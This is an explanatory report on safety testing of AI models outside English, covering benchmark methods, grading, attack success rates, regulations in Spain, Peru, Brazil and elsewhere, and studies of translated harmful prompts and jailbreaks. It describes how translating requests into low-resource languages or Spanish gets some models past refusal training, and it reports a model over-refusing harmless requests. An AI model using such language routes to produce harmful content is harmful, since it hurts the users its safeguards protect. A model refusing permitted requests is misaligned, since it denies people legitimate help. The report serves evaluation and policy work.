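# Safety evaluation of AI models used in non-English jurisdictions

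## What a safety evaluation measures and how language enters it

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model avoids harmful output or actions. The evaluator usually gives a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a fixed set of prompts it should refuse, then grades its responses. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and academics run them to compare models. Several governments now have AI safety institutes, public bodies with a mandate to test advanced models or develop methods for testing them.

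Most of this testing happens in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications, over 90% of which covered only English. The models are also sold in Lima, São Paulo and Nairobi, to people who write in Spanish, Portuguese and Swahili and live under laws that the test designers may not know. How well an English score applies to these users depends on what it measures, and changing the language can alter that at every step of the test.

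### The steps of an evaluation

A safety evaluation starts with a list of harms. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which safety institutes and government offices from several countries agreed on five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to make a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse). The specific harms in such categories can depend on the country. For South Korea, Choi and colleagues include fraud around *jeonse*, the lump-sum deposit that Korean tenants hand to a landlord. They point out that nobody would arrive at this example by translating generic English prompts, which omit it to begin with.

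The institutes took 699 English prompts from three public collections and translated them into nine other languages, partly by hand and partly by machine, with native speakers checking the results. Such checks vary a good deal in thoroughness. For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of five Indian languages, native speakers checked whether a small sample of the translations was fluent and kept the harmful intent. More intensive checking finds more errors. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts in MultiJail, a well-known collection whose makers describe it as natively translated. They found notable problems or worse in about 11% of the prompts. One request about hot-wiring a car had become a request about warming it.

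An evaluator running a model sets the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's words), the degree of randomness in the output and the number of tries per prompt, though headlines rarely mention these choices. The number of tries matters because a model can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. Zhang and colleagues ran each MultiJail prompt ten times on 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They found that responses were least consistent in languages with little digital text, such as Swahili and Javanese, so a single run gives a less reliable figure in those languages than in English.

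Evaluators must then grade thousands of responses, and to reduce costs they now mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the institutes in the joint exercise belong, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to use the same criteria and graders for all the outputs they compare, and to check an LLM judge against human judgements on a sample. The same judge may still apply a different standard in each language. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 46.6% of a sample of Igbo answers harmful, and 57.1% of the same answers after translation.

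The last step is arithmetic. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that draw a response graded unsafe, so lower is safer:

ASR = responses graded unsafe ÷ responses evaluated

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies this formula to prompts with a jailbreak added. It also reports the unsafe-response rate for the same prompts without the jailbreak, since a model may already be answering some of those. Much of the multilingual literature uses the term ASR more loosely, reporting it for plain harmful requests too.

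### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 harmful prompts through a model in English, then runs Spanish translations of those prompts through the same model. The figures below are invented.

| Outcome | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or other appropriate reply | 92 | 81 |
| Incoherent or irrelevant reply, graded safe | 0 | 5 |
| Harmful answer to the intended request, graded unsafe | 8 | 9 |
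| Harmless answer to a mistranslated prompt, graded unsafe | 0 | 5 |
| **Attack success rate** | **8%** | **14%** |

Overall, the model appears nearly twice as unsafe in Spanish as in English, but the transcripts include ten Spanish cases whose results don't reliably show how safe it is. In five, the translator had turned a harmful request into a harmless one. The model complied, and the grader marked the reply unsafe because the English original was labeled harmful, which raised the Spanish unsafe rate. In the other five, the model produced text unrelated to the request. The grader passed these replies as safe because they contained nothing harmful, which lowered the rate, but we don't know how the model would have responded if it had understood the requests.

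If one of the eight harmful English answers came from the ten affected prompts, removing those prompts from both languages leaves 7 harmful answers out of 90 (7.8%) in English and 9 out of 90 (10%) in Spanish. The gap shrinks from six percentage points to about two, a difference of two answers that a second run of the same test might well reverse.

Bad translation seems to distort results on particular test items far more than it distorts averages. Among the 50 MultiJail items with the largest unexplained loss of safety outside English, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Across the whole set, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in that unexplained loss.

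Incoherent replies are mainly a problem with weaker models and with languages that have little training text. The usual grading scheme has no separate category for non-engagement, meaning irrelevant or incoherent replies, so it counts them as safe even though the model did not refuse. Choi and colleagues therefore report non-engagement separately. Among the 27 locally developed models they tested, those with a low attack success rate (ASR) tended to have a high rate of non-engagement. Zhang and colleagues audited the Grok models and found non-engagement in only 2.2% of replies. The example's rate of five in a hundred would be high for a leading model in Spanish, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

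Even a clean test supports fewer comparisons than people draw from it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that a specified kind of attack succeeds against a specified system, under a specified definition of success. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is a valid measurement. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. That comparison is worthless even if both figures are accurate.

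The measured rate of unsafe answers depends on how many times an evaluator tries each prompt. If a prompt has a 5% chance of drawing an unsafe answer on each independent try, it has about a 40% chance of drawing at least one in ten tries, so an evaluator who counts any success in ten will report a far higher rate than one who tries once. A fair comparison between English and Spanish needs the same requests, settings, number of tries and definition of harm, plus a grader that is equally accurate in both languages. Equal grader accuracy is the hardest of these to achieve. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a short derivation of how a grader with unequal error rates can reverse the ranking of two attacks, and the same reasoning applies to two languages.

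A model can also achieve a low ASR by refusing ordinary users' harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the harmful prompts but refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless ones.

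### Translated, localised and native-authored prompts

A translated prompt is an English item put into another language with its content unchanged. Every item has an English original, so the evaluator can compare answers pair by pair. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) offers seven English collections in 11 languages for this purpose. Translated prompts are the right way to test whether safety training conducted mostly in English carries over to other languages. They cannot reveal a harm that has no English original, and Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Translation?* that some harms survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or disappear.

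To localise a prompt, the evaluator keeps the request but adapts its references to the country's institutions, places and customs. Neuwinger and colleagues made translated and localised versions of English prompts by removing the words that made each prompt harmful, translating the rest, and filling the gaps with either generic or local terms. The two versions, otherwise identical in wording, drew unsafe answers about equally often. However, of the behaviours where the model failed on either version, it failed on both for fewer than half, so an evaluator who used only translations would have missed many of the failures.

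Localising has a limit too, because it keeps the underlying English list of harms. Mustafa and Wu (2026) make this criticism in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks. They cite a data set whose builders replaced the American Social Security number with India's Aadhaar number and called the result cultural adaptation.

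A native-authored prompt is written in the target language by people who know the country, and it can cover harms that have no category in the English list. But it usually has no English equivalent, so if a model does badly on prompts written in Lima, the rate alone doesn't show whether the model is less safe in Spanish or the prompts are harder. Native-authored prompts are also hard to assemble. According to Mustafa and Wu, a hate-speech collection for 15 African languages took more than 20 institutions to put together, and only 8 of their 37 benchmarks are wholly native-authored; 25 are hybrids. *XL-SafetyBench* falls in between, since language models drafted its prompts in each country's language and two native speakers per country chose among the drafts.

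### The model and the product around it

An AI app used in Bogotá consists of more than a model. The company that runs the app adds its own system prompt and often filters, which are separate classifiers that block some prompts before they reach the model and some responses before they reach the user. Any of these parts may work in English and fail in Spanish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that it remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately so that developers can tell which part to fix.

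Filters can fail badly in some languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a Singaporean test of WildGuard, an open moderation model, which scored 78.89% on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and 2.32% on Tamil, which people in the same city use on the same platforms. These are F1 scores, which combine how much harmful content a filter catches with how much of the content it flags is harmful. Filters can also make the opposite mistake. Mustafa and Wu report that a type of filter that treats statistically unusual text as a likely attack blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali.

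For a country that relies on imported models (those developed and controlled abroad), which of these layers a test covers depends on how the tester accesses the model. Downloaded weights come without the filters on the developer's servers, while the public app includes all of them and doesn't let the tester switch them off. Access through a programming interface falls between the two. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. Without that record, readers can't tell whether a published rate describes the model or the product.

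### Spanish as a language and Peru as a jurisdiction

Researchers sort languages by how much digital text is available for training. Spanish is a high-resource language and isiZulu is a low-resource one. Bengali commonly counts as low-resource even though it has about 230 million native speakers. Models learn Spanish from a great deal of text, so their worst results in Swahili or Javanese are weak evidence of how they perform in Spanish.

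Mustafa and Wu distinguish a scarcity of data from a scarcity of evaluations and a scarcity of institutions able to build them. A Spanish-speaking country can have plenty of data but few evaluations and few institutions able to build them. Safety data can also be scarce in languages with abundant general text. DuoGuard, a filter advertised for 29 languages, started from data that was 81.4% English, with French, Spanish and German together making up less than 19%.

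The larger complication is that countries sharing a language have different laws. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, each with its own criminal code, electoral rules and regulators. Spain permits abortion on request in the first fourteen weeks, while Peru treats it as a crime unless the woman's life or health is at serious risk, so the same question in Spanish can need a different answer in each country. Testing a model in Spanish is therefore not enough to show that its answers fit the law in either one.

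Existing methods tend to blur the distinction between a language and the countries where it is spoken. Neuwinger and colleagues drew their local references from one "cultural card" per language, which suits Icelandic better than Spanish because Spanish is spoken in many countries. Choi and colleagues work country by country, and 25 of the 50 harm subcategories in each country's jailbreak test are specific to that country, but Spain is the only Spanish-speaking country among their ten. Similarly, Mustafa and Wu review an Arabic collection written by native speakers from eight countries, but roughly two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

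Researchers can measure the effects of language and local setting separately. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, used 670 prompts in four versions: in English with American institutions and places, in English with Korean ones, and in Korean with each. Another 565 prompts with no local references came in both languages. Across 14 models, on a 100-point scale of harm weighted by severity, switching to Korean lowered the average score by about 10 points, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. An equivalent study for Spanish would keep the language fixed and change the setting from Spain to Mexico to Peru.

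A Peruvian official reading an English safety report would need answers to four questions. Do the English results hold in Spanish? Are there tests that reflect Peruvian law and institutions? Is the grading of Spanish responses reliable enough to trust the rates? Could a regulator in Lima run any of these tests on a foreign developer's model?

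## What laws in non-English jurisdictions require to be tested

The EU's AI Act and Peru's AI regulation both require tests of some AI systems, but neither specifies which language to test in. Their language rules concern documents and explanations. A company could therefore, without breaking any of the Act's language rules, give a Spanish regulator a file in Spanish that reports tests run entirely in English.

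What testing under a law can reveal about a model depends on the language of the tests, who has to run them, what result is good enough, and whether the authority may run its own. The EU has the most detailed rules on the last three points, though several of them do not apply yet.

### The EU AI Act in Spain

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in Spain. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 of the Act covers companies outside the EU that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, so an American developer that does so is bound even if it has no Spanish office. Most of the testing duties fall on providers, which develop a system, or have one developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name. Fewer fall on deployers, such as banks or ministries, which use the system in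 their work.

The EU AI Act's duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 9 requires the provider to test such a system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum scores, and the technical standards that are supposed to supply the detail are late.

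Article 10 comes closest to a rule about the language of testing. The data used to train and test a high-risk system must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. A regulator could reasonably argue that a system for benefit applicants in Seville therefore needs testing in Spanish as applicants actually write it. But the provider decides this first, and for most high-risk uses it also certifies its own compliance.

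The EU AI Act is much more explicit about the language of paperwork than about the language of testing. On request, a provider must give the authority its documentation in an official EU language that the member state chooses. It must also translate its declaration that the system complies. These rules help an inspector in Spain read a test report, but they don't govern which language the testers use.

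None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for free-standing systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists access to essential services among the uses with the December 2027 date.

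Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A Spanish ministry could therefore install a high-risk benefits system today and run it until August 2030 without anyone having to show that it meets Article 15. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change and bring the date forward.

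Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whatever language the systems are used in. The ban covers systems built for the purpose, and any other system where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble mentions refusal training and content filters as possible safeguards, and treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or reduce it enough. An image generator whose filter worked in English but reliably failed in Spanish would have trouble meeting that standard. The preamble also protects legitimate red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour from a system, when the aim is to check compliance with the ban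 on child sexual abuse material.

### Who can test a general-purpose model in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The European Commission's AI Office enforces this requirement. Its full enforcement role began on 2 August 2026, a date the omnibus did not change, ComplexDiscovery reported.

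Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can do so to investigate a systemic risk, or when the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance. The article does not limit these evaluations to English. This power is much stronger than any in the Latin American texts below. Because it belongs to the AI Office, a Spanish agency that wants a model tested in Catalan would have to persuade the office to do it.

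Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for evaluations with external validity, meaning that the results should be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, but it doesn't list languages to test in. The AI Office could argue that an English-only evaluation lacks external validity for users of the EU's 23 other official languages, but a developer could dispute this. The chapter also concentrates on four large-scale risks, which don't include everyday errors such as wrong advice about a Spanish pension. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

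Spain's AI supervisor is the Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), based in A Coruña. Its 2023 statute gives it inspection, sanctioning and advisory functions. Under the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and its training and testing data from the provider, remotely if necessary. The authority can see source code under stricter conditions. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask it to organise a technical test of a high-risk system when the documents leave doubt about whether there was a breach.

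The omnibus moved some of this supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office alone now supervises the provider when the same company or group develops both the model and the system built on it, as with ChatGPT and Gemini. There are a few exceptions, such as the administration of justice. National authorities still supervise chatbots that other companies build on those models, unless the chatbots are part of a very large online platform or search engine. They also supervise most deployers, including public agencies.

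If AESIA suspects a breach in an app under the AI Office's remit, it can send a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The AI Office can then order access to the system and inspect premises within the EU. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover to force compliance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as stronger, centralised enforcement, which is fair. But it also means that the office with the strongest powers is further from the country whose laws and ways of speaking a local test would need to reflect.

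### Peru's regulation

Peru has a general AI law in force, Law 31814 of 2023. It sets out principles, and most of the regulatory detail is in a later decree, as the Argentine research centre CELE notes. That decree, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). It bans some uses of AI, classes others as high-risk and treats the rest as acceptable. High-risk uses include deciding who can access social programmes or who gets priority.

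Testing requirements depend mainly on whether an organization is public or private. Article 29 requires public bodies to carry out periodic digital security audits that identify and correct "vulnerabilities and biases" in their AI systems. They must do this before a system goes live and throughout its operation, whatever its level of risk. For high-risk systems, Article 30 also requires them to analyze the impact on fundamental rights before launch. Article 32 makes the same analysis voluntary for private companies, and the government promotes official recognition for those that do it.

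The decree does not specify what an audit must cover. One auditor could send a chatbot several hundred harmful or misleading requests in Peruvian Spanish, another could check passwords, servers and a few summary statistics, and both might plausibly claim to have met Article 29. Public bodies that develop AI must also use ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, so compliance is weak evidence of how a particular model responds.

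No article specifies a language for testing. Article 25 requires explanations of automated decisions in language the affected user can understand, but this too applies to what people read rather than to testing. An official who wanted wider testing, for example in Quechua, could cite Article 12, which requires AI-based digital services to consider the needs of vulnerable groups, or the high-risk category, which extends to certain uses with a high probability of cultural bias. Neither provision obliges officials to require such testing.

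The supervisor is the Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital, an office under the prime minister. It can issue technical alerts and request information to assess how a system works and what risks it poses. The decree gives it no express power to enter a developer's systems or run tests on a model. The office can still test a public chatbot as any user could, within the developer's terms of use.

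The body that enforces Peru's decree does so indirectly. It reports to the Comptroller General any officials who fail to implement the rules, and refers suspected rights violations to whichever authority handles them. A bill before Peru's Congress would make breaches of the law and its regulation punishable under each sector's existing regime. The decree doesn't require foreign developers to appoint a representative in Peru.

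The duties are phased in. National government bodies, Congress and the courts had until September 2026 to comply. Regional governments, public universities and the social health insurer have until September 2027, and larger municipalities have until September 2028. The public-sector duties are optional for the smallest categories of municipality, depending on their resources.

### The bills in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico

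Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill sorts systems by risk, according to their impact on people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level. For high-risk systems, the Senate's text includes an assessment of the system's effects on rights and tests of reliability, which cover qualities such as robustness and accuracy. It bases the tests on the sector and type of application rather than on language.

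The bill's testing duties will not be binding until Congress passes it. It has been in the lower house since 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026 the house's rapporteur was still drafting a report, and the speaker, Hugo Motta, made any vote conditional on an agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). In July Congress postponed the vote until after the 2026 elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The text could also change before final approval, as the industry federation FIEMG (2025) cautioned.

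Chile's AI bill, Boletín 16821-19, is in the Senate. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* describes four risk levels, stricter duties for AI in areas such as health and employment, and a new institution that would audit high-risk systems and impose fines. The bill covers importers and distributors as well as providers and deployers, so the regulator could hold someone in Chile responsible for a foreign product.

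The government wants to replace the bill. In August 2026 the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called it "incongruous" and cited the United States and Singapore as models, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The government promised a full replacement text but had not filed it when a Senate committee unanimously approved the existing bill in principle in November. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments. The audit powers in the current text may be removed during that process.

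Colombia and Mexico were also still considering bills in mid-2026. Colombia's government bill, PL 043/2025, sorts AI systems into risk tiers, and a Mexican bill led by the governing party, Morena, uses a "traffic light" system to rate risk. Both bills drew on the EU's law, but neither had created an enforceable duty to test a model in Spanish or any other language.

### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, and to report the results to the science ministry. Foreign companies above certain size thresholds must appoint a representative in Korea if they have no office there. The ministry can demand documents and inspect business premises. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the ministry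 announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

Whether the developer's duty applies to a model depends on computing power, not on how the model performs in Korean. Lee and colleagues ran their Korean-language tests with the Korea AI Safety Institute as research, and the Act doesn't require developers to repeat them.

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. The technical standards used in those assessments could require testing in Vietnamese. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a contact point in Vietnam, which gives the regulator someone to write to when the developer is abroad. Peru's decree leaves that problem open.

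### A benefits chatbot in Spain, Peru and Brazil

Suppose a national benefits agency hires a local company to build a chatbot on an American developer's model. In one version, the chatbot explains the rules to anyone who asks. In the other, it questions applicants and screens them for eligibility.

| | Spain | Peru | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It explains the rules** | No specific test of the chatbot; the provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI | The agency must audit it before launch and during operation | No test under a general AI law |
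| **It screens applicants** | The provider must test accuracy and robustness, and the agency must assess effects on rights, from December 2027 or, for systems already in use, by August 2030 | The agency must also analyse the impact on rights before launch | No test under a general AI law; the Senate's bill would require tests and an impact assessment |
| **Language of the test** | Not specified | Not specified | No duty in force |
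| **Testing by the authority** | Possible for high-risk systems once the duties apply | May request information; no express power to test | The data protection authority may audit some automated decisions for discrimination |

In Spain, what the law requires depends largely on whether the agency buys a system that screens applicants or a chatbot that only explains the rules. The high-risk category covers systems intended to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The chatbot seems to fall outside it. But if the chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a pension, she may never apply, and she would lose the same money as if a screening system had rejected her.

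If the agency has the chatbot built and launches it under its own name, it may count as the provider as well as the deployer, and would then have to do the testing itself or get its contractor to do it. The separate assessment of effects on rights is less demanding. The agency describes who will use the system, what could go wrong and how staff will oversee it, and could do all of this without asking the chatbot any questions.

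Peru's duty to audit covers both versions of the chatbot and already applies to national bodies, so on paper Peru requires more than Spain does today. But the audit is meant to find vulnerabilities and biases, and an auditor could complete it without checking whether the advice is correct. The local company may have until September 2029 to meet its own duties, because that is the deadline for uses outside the listed sectors, and social benefits aren't named among the sectors with early deadlines.

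Many of the agency's clients will speak Quechua or Aymara. Peru's 2011 law on indigenous languages gives them rights to use those languages in dealings with the state, but a right to service in Quechua doesn't oblige the agency to test its chatbot in that language.

Brazil has no general AI law, but its data protection law, the LGPD, gives people some protection in the screening case. People can ask for a review of decisions made solely by automated processing of their personal data. If the organisation responsible refuses to explain its criteria on grounds of trade secrecy, the data protection authority may audit the processing for discrimination. The authority can use this power only after a decision has been made, and it wouldn't usually cover a chatbot that merely gave bad advice.

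None of the three countries clearly requires anyone to check whether the version that explains the rules gives correct answers in the language people use.

### Whether importing countries should copy the EU's law

The Latin American texts follow the EU's main structure of prohibited uses, high-risk uses and duties that rise with risk. The objection to copying it is that the EU's rules depend on leverage over developers. A company that defies the AI Office risks losing access to a market of about 450 million people, and its EU offices can be inspected. Peru has a much smaller market, and few frontier developers have anything in Lima to inspect. If a developer in California ignores a request for test results, the Peruvian secretariat can do little. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns more generally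 that fragmented AI rules could marginalise countries with less infrastructure and technical capacity.

Peru's decree copied the EU AI Act's high-risk list but has no counterpart to Article 92, so it regulates how Peruvian institutions use a model without giving anyone an express right to examine the model itself. The Brazilian Senate's text goes further, with provisions on general-purpose models and systemic risk, but it isn't law.

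An importing country can still enforce duties on its own deployers. In a ministry in Lima, for example, officials answer to the Comptroller General. When the ministry contracts for a chatbot, it can demand test results before it pays. If the developer won't cooperate, the ministry must still audit the chatbot and can refuse to launch it.

For language, this reply is stronger than it first appears. To find out how a chatbot answers benefits questions in Peruvian Spanish, the agency needs access to the chatbot and people who know the benefits system. It doesn't need the model's weights or training data, which matter more for explaining a failure or correcting it at the source. If it finds a serious problem, it can change the chatbot's standing instructions, add a filter or choose another supplier.

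But the reply covers only cases where an institution provides the model to the user. A Peruvian who asks a chatbot app about a pension has no local deployer, and the decree excludes personal use. The critics are largely right about consumer apps, because only the developer could be made to test and fix them.

Chile might instead abandon the EU model before it becomes law. Experts interviewed for *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) said the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. The effect on evaluation depends largely on which duties lawmakers drop. A lighter law could remove most of the paperwork and still require public agencies to test their chatbots in the languages their clients use.

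Peru would not need a new law to require public bodies to test high-risk systems in Spanish and, where their users speak it, in Quechua. The decree authorises the secretariat to set detailed rules for impact analyses of these systems by its own resolution.

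## Experiments that translate the same harmful requests

The cheapest way for a Peruvian agency to test a model in Spanish would be to translate an English test and compare the answers. Researchers have run experiments like this since 2023. The two best-known early ones found OpenAI's models much less safe in languages such as Bengali and Zulu, and people still cite them as proof that models are unsafe outside English. Neither included Spanish, and experiments that do have found some models less safe in Spanish than in English and others safer.

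### The 2023 results

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages to create the MultiJail collection. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text that developers use to train models. The high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) each made up more than 1% of the archive, while the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) each made up less than 0.1%.

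The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 3.60% of prompts in the high-resource languages and 10.16% in the low-resource ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 4.34% and 14.92%. These results are the source of the claim that low-resource languages are about three times as risky. That comparison excludes English, which had a lower rate of unsafe answers than any of the nine languages included. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to three of the 315 prompts in English (0.95%) and eight in Italian, the closest of the nine languages to Spanish. A difference of five prompts is weak evidence for a general claim.

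In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported a far larger effect. They machine-translated 520 requests from AdvBench, an English collection of harmful instructions, into 12 languages and graded the answers by hand. The same version of GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. The rate in Italian was 0.58%, slightly below English.

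The headline figure of 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four low-resource languages, and no single language came near that rate. This gives the attacker four tries, while the English figure allows one. The fair comparison is with the four high-resource languages pooled the same way, which gave 11%, so the gap is still very large.

One of the four was Guarani, an official language of Paraguay and the only indigenous language of Latin America in the test. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16% of the Guarani requests, and another 66% of its replies were neither harmful nor refusals. Often it just named the language or translated the request into English. The low rate of harmful answers is therefore weak evidence of how safe GPT-4 was in Guarani, and a test in Quechua could easily have the same problem.

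### Newer models

Translation alone is much less effective at getting harmful answers from later models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, translated MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, isiXhosa, isiZulu and Kiswahili (Swahili) and sent them to seven models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

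The improvement is smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest, though. They compare their results with a rate of 83.49% that they attribute to GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili in 2023. That figure must come from a separate set of runs in which Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak to every prompt. For plain requests, the three low-resource languages in MultiJail averaged 14.92% and Bengali alone reached 28.25%, so Swahili can't have been above about 17%. Marx and Dunaiski also kept only the 47 prompts that survived machine translation best, so DeepSeek's 17.4% amounts to about eight answers.

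In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages, this time including Spanish. They used the 200 plain requests in HarmBench, another English collection, first on their own and then with each of two published jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of answers that their LLM judge, GPT-4o, labelled unsafe.

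| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Spanish | Jailbreak A, English | Jailbreak A, Spanish | Jailbreak B, English | Jailbreak B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0 | 61.0 | 44.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 4.0 | 66.5 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 8.5 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 5.0 | 59.5 | 32.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
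| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 57.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |

On plain requests, most differences between English and Spanish were small, with some favoring English and others Spanish. Each prompt counts for half a percentage point, so Sonnet 4's apparent advantage in Spanish is a difference of four prompts. The old gap for low-resource languages had mostly closed in the two commercial models but not in the open ones. Llama 3.1 70B gave unsafe answers to 49.5% of the plain requests in Telugu, while GPT-4o's rate in Telugu was 4.0%, the same as in English. The 2023 warning therefore still applied to a ministry that wanted to run one of these open models from downloaded weights.

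Under both jailbreaks, however, five of the six models were safer in Spanish than in English, though some only barely. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception. Jailbreak B failed against it in all 200 English attempts but succeeded 29 times in Spanish, which testing only in English would have missed. Sonnet 4 was also less safe in Spanish on AdvBench, where jailbreak A's success rate rose from 3% in English to 19% in Spanish.

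Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand high-resource languages better and so can follow complicated jailbreaks better in those languages. This explanation fits the results for Telugu, which was among the least safe languages for plain requests but the safest under both jailbreaks. It doesn't fit the results for Sonnet 4, which presumably understands English at least as well as Spanish. Telugu may also have ranked as safest partly because models gave incoherent replies instead of refusing. Atil and colleagues publish only the unsafe rates, not the share of incoherent replies, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

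They also tried a simple defence, a prompt asking the model to check its own answer. In Spanish, this cut GPT-4o's rate under jailbreak A from 44% to about 14%, but it raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate on plain requests from 16% to 25%. An agency that adds a safety instruction to a small open model would need to test whether the instruction helps.

### Longer conversations

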